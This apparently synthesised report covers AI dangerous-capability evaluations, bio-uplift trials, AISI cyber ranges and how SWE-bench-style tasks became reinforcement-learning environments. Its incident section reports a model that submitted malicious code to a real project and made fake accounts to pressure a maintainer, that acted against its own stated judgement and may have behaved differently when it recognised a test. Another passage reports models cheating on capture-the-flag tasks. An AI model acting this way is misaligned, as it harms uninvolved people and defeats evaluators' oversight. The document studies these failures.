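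Trials like this are easy to misread as proof of safety. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to call the system safe only after testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

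Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus and compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company acknowledged a small sample, an outlier and a lack of statistical significance, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models can't establish that on its own, because both might help equally.

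### Why the scores and the trial disagreed

Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on tests such as the VCT, so the same generation of models produced both high component scores and a weak laboratory result. One possible explanation is that novices don't know how to get useful answers from a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, including questions from LAB-Bench and the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using models from about the same time as Active Site's were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

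So novices could use a model's knowledge to write much better answers, although they didn't make full use of it, since the models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge. Poor questioning therefore can't fully explain why the laboratory gain was so small. Some of the difficulty lay in the physical work. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as judging the health of cells more easily from a demonstration than from text. The models also often recommended the wrong materials in the task that required assembling DNA, and novices were badly placed to notice.

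The laboratory trial did not test the whole task. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the stages as separate exercises rather than as one project. Someone working alone would face further obstacles, so even a large uplift in this trial would not have shown that a novice could carry out the whole process.

The result affected expert opinion, as Open Philanthropy had hoped whole-task tests would. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported that their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. The trial can't be credited with all of the narrowing, since people often converge when they see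 what others think. But the post for METR also reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The forecasters expected a future trial showing fivefold uplift to go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

Cybench is a suite of capture-the-flag exercises. Each exercise hides a string of characters, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model proves it has broken in by producing the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of narrow tasks, which test skills such as exploiting websites and figuring out how a program works without its source code.

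By May 2026 the best models could solve nearly all the tasks in that suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

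*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two AISI cyber ranges that test whole attacks, one a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. The range can therefore reveal a difference that the narrow tasks could hardly show. Ten attempts each is too few to confirm the difference, though, because two equally capable models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

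The tests also gave different results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that one performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the narrow tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. It therefore estimated the gap behind the leading models at four to seven months. An official with only the narrow scores would have assumed a four-month gap and might have thought defenders had less time to prepare than they did.

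Even the ranges are easier than real attacks, because the networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to the system. AISI is adding active defences, and says it can't yet tell how the results would apply to well-protected systems.

AISI uses its measurements to inform the British government's preparations, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. It measures the pace of change with the narrow suite. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. It had only two ranges, too few to calculate a doubling time, but it cites them as further evidence that models can sustain a long attack.

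### Slow trials and weak assistance

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. According to the METR post, companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release, and money is less of a barrier than people assume. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it also occupied four people for more than a year.

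The delay matters more when novices fail, because that finding covers only the models they used. If they succeed with one model, evaluators can reasonably worry about any stronger model that follows. Anthropic has since made a similar distinction between model generations. The radio station WDBO reported the company's view that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence about current models is no longer certain.

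The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further by predicting uplift from benchmark scores and using new trials as spot checks. Researchers would need results from many comparable trials to fit a formula for these predictions, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that companies currently use different tasks and grading methods.

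A second objection is that a failed test may reflect the help a model received more than its abilities. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that extra prompting would have changed the result. The objection is stronger for the cyber ranges, where AISI found that performance kept rising as it allowed models more computation, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expected further gains beyond its limit of 100 million tokens, so a failure on the ranges shows only that the model did not succeed with the computation it was given.

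Evaluators can partly answer this objection by running the model alone as well as with people. In a trial of Mythos Preview in early 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors. In five runs as an agent, with more tools and no human partner, the model averaged 4.0. The similar scores suggest that the participants weren't the main obstacle, though better tools might have improved both. On the VCT, by contrast, the same model scored 57%, more than twice the experts' average.

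Component tests have similar problems. Anthropic found that faulty tool calls had slightly lowered one model's scores on its automated biology tests. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that all five models in an AISI study tried shortcuts or forbidden actions on capture-the-flag tasks. A model that gets the flag by breaking the rules earns a point without showing the skill the task was meant to measure.

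### A test that reached a real project

Realistic tests can also do harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

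The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Evaluators choose these settings because attackers use the internet and safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. But together the settings gave a capable model a way to reach people who had not agreed to take part. A closed network like AISI's ranges removes that danger but makes the test somewhat less realistic, and a quiz avoids the danger altogether.

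The incident also showed that the model's actions didn't match what it said. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who had only asked the question would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they recognized the test.

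In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Which tests the decisions rested on

Component tests contributed most to early judgments that models were safe enough, when models still scored below experts. AISI also used them to estimate how fast hacking ability is growing, which requires many tasks of known length. In both cases evaluators needed measurements they could easily repeat on each new model.

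Anthropic based its decision to activate ASL-3 in May 2025 mainly on tests of longer tasks and on expert judgment. Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on the VCT without triggering stricter protections, so another high score on that test was unlikely to be decisive. Reflection also used a whole-task trial to judge the risk of releasing Beam, but the trial was too weak to support Reflection's conclusion.

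Active Site's trial changed forecasts more than it changed safeguards. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it might relax Opus 4's protections if it found that the model did not need them. After the trial was published, Anthropic kept protections at least as strong on its new, stronger models. By June 2026 it was assuming that a new model could help novices with known weapons unless it found compelling evidence otherwise.

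AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models used both kinds of test, and so did Anthropic's June 2026 decision about Mythos 5. Anthropic was assessing whether the model could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The strongest sign that it could came from an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams with one. If the two kinds of team were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in five. The result therefore suggests that the model narrowed the specialists' advantage, but not that it reversed it.

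The model's result on an automated test of predicting how modified viral shells assemble was also evidence that it had the dangerous capability. As evidence against, Anthropic cited the weak original thinking and poor strategic judgment that experts had seen from the model in long exercises. In a separate trial, five teams wrote plans for a biological catastrophe, and each plan turned out to have a critical gap. The company decided that Mythos 5 fell just short of the threshold but still restricted advanced biology research in Fable 5, the version for general release. It now offers a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organizations because of the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

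These judgments depend on very few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same determination for Mythos 5.1, noted that some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

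## How SWE-bench became a pattern for training environments

A developer would struggle to train a model on Anthropic's two-day planning trial, because biosecurity specialists had to grade every plan. Software is easier to grade because a program can run the finished code and check within minutes whether it works, even if an agent took dozens of steps to write it. SWE-bench uses this kind of automatic check to test whether models can repair real software. Since late 2024, researchers and AI companies have made hundreds of thousands of training tasks in much the same way.

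SWE-bench, the test whose pattern developers copied for training, has also been used to judge risk. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked for clear descriptions and fair grading. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this work was part of the company's Preparedness Framework, a system for tracking dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key component of the framework's "medium" level of risk from autonomous models.

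### How SWE-bench builds a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store each project's code in a repository and discuss changes to it. Someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature opens an issue to describe it. A programmer with a solution submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Many programmers include automatic tests to show that their fix works.

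Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used these records to make a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code with and without each fix. If the software would not install, or no test went from failing to passing, they discarded the pull request. This left 2,294 tasks, each with four main parts:

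- the text of the issue, which averages 195 words;
- the repository as it stood before the fix, with an average of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code;
- one or more tests that fail on the old code and must pass after the repair;
- other tests that already pass and must keep passing.

Suppose an issue reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February in leap years. One test enters 29 February 2024 and fails until the program accepts that date. Another enters 30 February and passes as long as the program rejects it. A model that turned off all date checking would pass the first test but fail the second.

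The model gets only the issue and the old code, according to Epoch AI's description of SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator withholds the tests and the original programmer's fix. The model's fix can differ from the programmer's, but it must pass all the tests for the task to count as solved.

The original fixes change about 33 lines on average, so a model has to find a few relevant lines in a large body of code. Claude 2, the best model in the first experiments, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it. It solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues showed it the files that the original fix had changed, and 5.9% when they showed it little more than the lines that needed changing. Finding the fault was an obstacle, but the model usually failed even when it was shown where the fault was.

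Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their method would work on any Python repository with little human effort. They wanted to use it to add test tasks newer than a model's training data. The method can also supply training tasks for as long as programmers keep fixing bugs in public repositories.

### The training loop

The issue, the old code and the tests already provide the three parts of a training environment: a task, a setting and a grader. The developer only has to add a program that runs many attempts and updates the model. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. For a bug repair it works like this:

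1. The training program picks a task and starts several copies of its setting, so every attempt begins with the same faulty code.
2. The model makes one attempt in each copy. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a fix or runs out of steps.
3. The grader runs the tests and gives each rollout a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
4. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the rollout's advantage.
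5. The program adjusts the model to make the choices in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and the choices in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. It then starts again with the updated model.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write the fourth step as

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (σ + δ)

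where *R*ᵢ is the score of rollout *i*, *R̄* is the group's mean score and σ is its standard deviation. The last term, δ, is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when all the scores are the same.

In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two passes, each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Squaring these distances gives 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. The average of the eight squares is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on how the developer calculates the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squares by seven instead of eight, as statisticians often do with samples, gives advantages of about 1.62 and −0.54.

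The program applies a rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. If a successful rollout included a pointless search, the update makes that search more likely too. Useful actions get reinforced more than pointless ones only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures. The program doesn't train the model on text that came from the environment, such as error messages, because the model didn't write it. It also limits how much one update can change the model.

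### What SWE-bench lacked for training

SWE-bench came with a training set of 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other repositories. Jimenez and colleagues did not require these fixes to come with tests, and they supplied no environments for running the code. A model could therefore learn to imitate the finished fixes but could not test its own. Jimenez and colleagues trained two versions of the open model CodeLlama this way. When a search program chose which files to show the models, neither solved more than 0.70% of the test tasks. When shown the files that the original fix had changed, the larger model solved 91 of the 2,294 tasks, or about 4%. The test tasks did have working environments, but they would no longer have been a fair test of a model trained on them.

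Settings are hard to make because an old version of a project may need particular versions of many other programs. Pan, Wang and colleagues made them for 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories that are not in SWE-bench, and described the work in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2025; SWE-Gym first released December 2024). They used SWE-bench's scripts to extract the tasks and to check that the original fixes made more tests pass. Setting up the software took about 200 hours of human work, and the finished settings filled six terabytes.

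Pan and colleagues used SWE-Gym mainly to produce worked examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen family to imitate the 491 attempts that passed the tests. The largest model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. This increase of 13.6 percentage points is the largest from training in the paper's main results, although the abstract mentions gains of up to 19 points.

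Part of the improvement came from the models repeating themselves less. Before training, the smallest model repeated the same action three times in a row in 40% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified. After training, it did so in 21%.

The models had less success learning from their own work. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of the largest model's successful attempts to its training examples, its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They thought a better reinforcement-learning method or a stronger starting model might solve the problem.

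### Making more tasks with less human work

SWE-Gym needed a human-written issue, a fix and tests for every task, which limited it. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) started instead from commits, the individual changes that programmers save as they work. If a commit had no suitable tests, they generated some. A language model then wrote an issue from the code change and the failing tests. This produced 8,135 tasks, or 4,578 after they removed every repository that also appears in SWE-bench.

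A Qwen model trained on Claude's successful rollouts on these tasks reached 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Jain and colleagues also trained one model on 400 rollouts from real issues and another on 400 from generated issues. The models scored 28.0% and 27.8% respectively, so the generated issues worked about as well for training.

Several of SWE-bench's creators made the bugs themselves for *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). They installed a working version of each project and then damaged its code. A language model rewrote functions badly or undid earlier fixes, and a program deleted conditions or changed operators. Any change that made a passing test fail could become a task.

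Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. That is less than three cents per task, although the price covers written issues for only about 10,000 of them. Song and colleagues estimated that one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19. At that price, a developer would spend far more on running the model than on making tasks.

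In a small comparison by Yang and colleagues, the kind of bug that models trained on affected their scores. Models scored 5.7% when the bugs came from asking a language model to add a mistake. They scored between 8.6% and 9.2%, too close to rank, when the bugs came from undoing fixes, having a language model rewrite functions from their descriptions, or using a program to insert bugs.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) returned to real issues and automated installation. A language model read each project's documentation, wrote installation instructions and revised them if they failed. This worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories, but the researchers tried so many that they still got 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. They designed the collection both for reinforcement learning and as a source of new test tasks.

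There were too many tasks to check by hand, so they used the human ratings collected for SWE-bench Verified to train a model to judge task quality. Work done to improve a test therefore also helped produce training material. But the automatic judge was weak. It was right 79% of the time about whether an issue was clear, no better than giving every issue the more common rating. It was right 67% of the time about whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common rating.

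### Reinforcement learning on the new tasks

A model trained on a stronger model's rollouts can catch up with it, but this is little help to a developer whose model is already the best. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger model. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (July 2025) described a coding agent that the company and the Agentica research team had trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone, using about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, with 512 copies of the environments running in parallel.

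Six days of training on 64 GPUs raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2%. The score reached 59% when the model made 16 attempts at each task and a separate procedure chose the best one.

The team made two changes to GRPO to address problems with it. First, it ignored rollouts that ran out of time or steps, even if their code passed the tests. In such a rollout, the model might fix the bug early without realizing it and then edit other files at random, and rewarding the whole rollout would encourage those edits. Second, the team stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. With eight rollouts per task, the absolute values of the advantages on a task with one pass add up to 66% of the total for a task with four passes if the division is kept, and 44%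 if it is removed.

Together AI reports that the team also tried training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith but saw little improvement. On many of those tasks every attempt failed, which gave the model nothing to learn from. A large supply of tasks isn't enough if too many are too hard for the model.

With this in mind, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks from SWE-rebench that had unclear issues, very large fixes or tests that gave inconsistent results, which left 7,249. They had a larger Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, attempt each task ten times, then trained it on its successful attempts. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%. Before training, the model often wrote commands in the wrong format, so some of the gain probably came from learning to use the agent's tools.

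Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39.0%. Partway through, the researchers removed tasks the model had never solved and tasks it was solving about two-thirds of the time. They also tested the model on two monthly batches of SWE-rebench tasks they had kept out of training. Its score rose from 14.5% to 35.0% on the May batch and from 14.6% to 31.7% on the June batch. The training therefore improved its performance on new tasks as well as on SWE-bench Verified, although the new tasks were also bug repairs graded by the same kind of tests.

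### From thousands of tasks to hundreds of thousands

By the end of 2025, AI companies were describing the same method in reports on their main models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks for reinforcement learning that DeepSeek made from GitHub issues and pull requests. The company kept a task only if the original fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes training tasks made from real issues, with tests that a fix should make pass and tests that it should not break.

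Both companies also built environments for other kinds of work. DeepSeek made 50,275 search tasks and 1,827 tasks with artificial settings. The GLM-5 developers made command-line tasks for agents, and tasks in which an agent produces slides and a program checks the layout.

Several much larger collections appeared in February 2026. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) extends the automated method to 20 programming languages and provides 32,079 tasks with ready-made environments, plus more than 120,000 with installation instructions. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) presents Scale-SWE, a collection of 100,000 Python tasks built by using language models to set up the software, write missing tests and describe the problems.

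*SWE-World* (2026) describes a way to train models without environments that run code. Its developers simulated the results of running the code, so they could use 16,600 tasks without installing any of the projects. They combined these with tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench.

The largest collection, *SWE-Universe*, came from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. They describe a pull request as a "gym" for training and evaluating coding agents.

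In their system, an agent sets up the software and writes a grading script, then checks that the script rejects the faulty code and accepts the fixed version. Some scripts passed this check without running the software, by searching the source code for the text of the fix. Such a script would fail a good repair that used different wording and could pass a broken one that contained the right phrase. Chen and colleagues had a second model reject these scripts. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 85.0% of the scripts could tell the faulty code from the fixed version, but only 77.8% did so by running the code.

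Chen and colleagues trained one Qwen model on 500,000 successful rollouts, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to more than 61%. Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's score from about 32% to 42% on a version of the benchmark with other programming languages. They also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship model at the time, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. They give no score for that model without this training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

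The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after training, with one attempt per task.

| Training tasks | Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | imitation of 491 rollouts | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | imitation of 3,321 rollouts | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | imitation of 5,016 rollouts | 6.8% | 40.2% |
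| R2E-Gym (DeepSWE) | Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning | 23% | 42.2% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen2.5-72B | own successes, then reinforcement learning | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | imitation of 71,498 rollouts | 22% | 64% |

The first three rows use the same starting model, but their results don't show that each new set of tasks was better than the last. The later teams used more rollouts, and Yang and colleagues also had a stronger teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on only 500 SWE-smith rollouts from older models produced a score of 28.2%, barely better than R2E-Gym at about the same size.

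The best models had improved even more. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of a post on why the company stopped using the benchmark, reports that the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. These scores can't be compared directly with Claude 2's 1.96% in 2023, because Claude 2 attempted the full benchmark and couldn't run code or explore the repository. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the rise came from environments like these and how much from larger models, better agent programs and other training.

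### Test items, the same recipe and commissioned copies

People often use "training on a benchmark" to describe several practices. It can mean training on the test's own items, on new tasks created by the same method, or on imitations that a developer pays a contractor to write. The evidence for each practice is different, as are the precautions that would prevent it.

Developers can expose models to test items unintentionally. SWE-bench uses popular public repositories, and developers collect public code for the early stages of training. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. More than half of the fixes were still present in those repositories.

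There is also direct evidence that models remember some of this material. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it.

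The effect of this exposure on scores is harder to determine. Wu and colleagues identified suspect tasks by checking whether a model could complete distinctive pieces of a repository's code, and whether the fix was in the repository before the model's training data ended. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a person one to four hours, removing the suspect ones lowered the success rates of most of the top ten systems by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The removed tasks may also have been easier, which could explain some of the drop.

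OpenAI was more pessimistic and said that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. Both findings can be true, because Wu and colleagues measured an overall effect, while OpenAI was concerned with tasks whose tests require details that the issue doesn't mention. A model that has seen the original fix may know those details, so exposure could matter a great deal for the last few points even if it explains little of the total score. Some developers now try to correct for exposure. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspect ones out of its headline scores.

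The training projects described above are evidence that developers can improve a model's score by training it on new tasks built the same way as the benchmark's. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE left out the repositories used in SWE-bench or SWE-bench Verified, as did Jain and colleagues and the DeepSWE team in their training runs. Chen and colleagues removed only the pull requests that overlapped with benchmarks, so their collection may include other bugs from the same repositories. The starting models may already have been trained on some SWE-bench fixes, but the additional training did not include them.

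Keeping SWE-bench's tasks secret would therefore not have prevented this kind of training, because a developer needed only a description of how to make the tasks and access to public code. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes the same progression, from fixed test sets assembled by hand to automated production of training environments. This history is strong evidence that realistic agent tests can give developers plenty to train on. Bug repairs can take an agent dozens of steps, yet they proved easy to produce in large numbers and grade automatically.

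A developer could also pay a contractor to write tasks that resemble a particular benchmark. This would be most useful when the benchmark is based on private material, because the developer couldn't collect similar tasks from the internet. None of these papers documents a developer doing this. Chen and colleagues say that other AI companies have built collections of 10,000 to 100,000 tasks without disclosing the technical details, but those companies may not have bought the tasks. DeepSeek, one of the companies they cite, made its own from GitHub. Barber and Denain use a SWE-bench-style repair to explain training environments, which suggests that the format is familiar in the industry, but not that anyone has commissioned copies of the benchmark. Evidence of such commissions would have to come from the companies that buy and sell environments.

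## Whether component skills are easier to train on than whole tasks

SWE-bench shows that developers can train on at least one kind of whole task, but component skills might still be much easier to train on. The best reason to think so is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from a group of rollouts only if some pass and others fail. A model that is mediocre at every step of a long task will almost never pass the whole task, but on any single step it would pass often and fail often.

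### How often a group has both passes and failures

Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p*, and the training program runs a group of *G* independent rollouts, each scored as a pass or a fail. The rollouts all pass with probability *p*ᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ. The chance that the group contains both results is therefore

1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result that the probability of a group giving the model nothing to learn from is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

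A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step task 60% of the time will pass the whole task about 0.6% of the time, if the steps are independent and it can't retry. At that rate, only about a third of groups of 64 rollouts contain both successes and failures, and the other groups give the developer nothing to train on. If the model practised one step alone, practically every group of 64 would contain both.

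Groups are often smaller than 64, which makes hard tasks even less useful. For half the groups to contain both passes and failures, the pass rate must be about 1% with groups of 64, but about 4% with groups of 16. The table uses groups of 16 and the same ten-step task.

| Success rate at each step | Pass rate on the whole task | Groups with both results, one step | Groups with both results, whole task |
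|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | over 99% | 9% |
| 70% | 3% | over 99% | 37% |
| 80% | 11% | 97% | 84% |
| 90% | 35% | 81% | over 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 15% | 80% |

When a model gets each step right 60% of the time, the component skill is far easier to train on than the whole task. At 90% the whole task is slightly better to train on, and at 99% it is much better, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from a step it nearly always gets right. A whole task's difficulty therefore makes it hard to train on only while models are weak at its steps.

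That protection ends at about the time the test becomes informative about risk. An agent that passes 35% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, which would show that it can do the task. By then a developer could train on the task efficiently. Training may even start to work before an evaluator sees a success. With a 70% success rate per step, an evaluator who ran the task twenty times would have a 44% chance of seeing at least one success, while a developer running a group of 64 attempts would have an 84% chance of getting both successes and failures.

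### Partial credit and easier versions

The calculation assumes that a rollout either passes or fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a reward with a range of values as one remedy for groups in which every rollout gets the same score. For example, two failed rollouts that meet three and seven of ten criteria can score 0.3 and 0.7, and the model can learn from the difference even if it has never passed.

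Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, which sells training environments, used this method on office work in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. They built a simulated computer-parts retailer with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. An agent might have to work out whether a customer qualifies for a refund, or check that the parts for a custom computer are compatible and quote a price. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task.

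An agent passed the evaluation only if it met every criterion, but its training reward was the share of criteria it met, as judged by a language model. Mehta and colleagues trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts for each, and tested it on 150 others. After one round through the training tasks, its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Here, partial credit led the model to finish more tasks, though a model could in principle collect credit for the easy criteria and never learn to finish.

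A developer can also start the model partway through a task. On the hard reasoning problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model with ordinary training solved about 35% within 16 attempts. The researchers gave the model the opening of a correct solution and let it continue, using longer openings for problems it found harder. The model then had a mix of passes and failures on many problems it had never solved. DeepMind's milestone method also starts agents partway through a task, so much the same technique can be used for both testing and training.

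Another approach is to start with short tasks and lengthen them. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. They linked the problems into chains, so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next, and rewarded the model only for the final answer. They trained copies of a small Qwen model in different ways, using equal computation for the first two kinds of training in the table.

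| Training | 1 problem | 2 linked | 3 linked | 4 linked | 5 linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 35% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Single problems only | 87% | 37% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 43% | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Chains of one, then two, up to five | 86% | 59% | 36% | 19% | 10% |

As the argument for whole tasks would predict, training only on chains of five problems didn't improve the model's score on chains of five. But gradually lengthening the chains nearly tripled that score, because each stage prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 16% of chains of four, which it had not yet practised, up from 7%. The order mattered too. Training on a random mixture of all five lengths left the model worse at chains of two than it had been with no training.

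Motwani and colleagues also proved a result about a simplified version of such tasks. If a developer trains only on the full task and rewards only the final result, the number of rollouts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the developer instead lengthens the task gradually or rewards every step, the number of rollouts grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages, and a real job may not divide so neatly into steps. But the result explains why training on a series of easier tasks can make a long task trainable much sooner than the success rate on the full task would suggest.

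### What funders and environment builders both want

In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks with partial credit and easier tasks so that scores would give advance warning. These features also make a benchmark easier to train on. Open Philanthropy also suggested starting an agent from a half-finished state.

People who build training environments want much the same features. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One researcher asked for a "smooth gradient" of difficulty. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks the model never passes with some it passes 5% or 30% of the time. As the model improves, it starts to pass some of the tasks it always failed before, and the developer can drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The tasks should also draw on shared skills, so that practice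 on one helps with others. A benchmark with a few very hard tasks and a series of easier ones leading up to them would meet both these requirements and the funder's.

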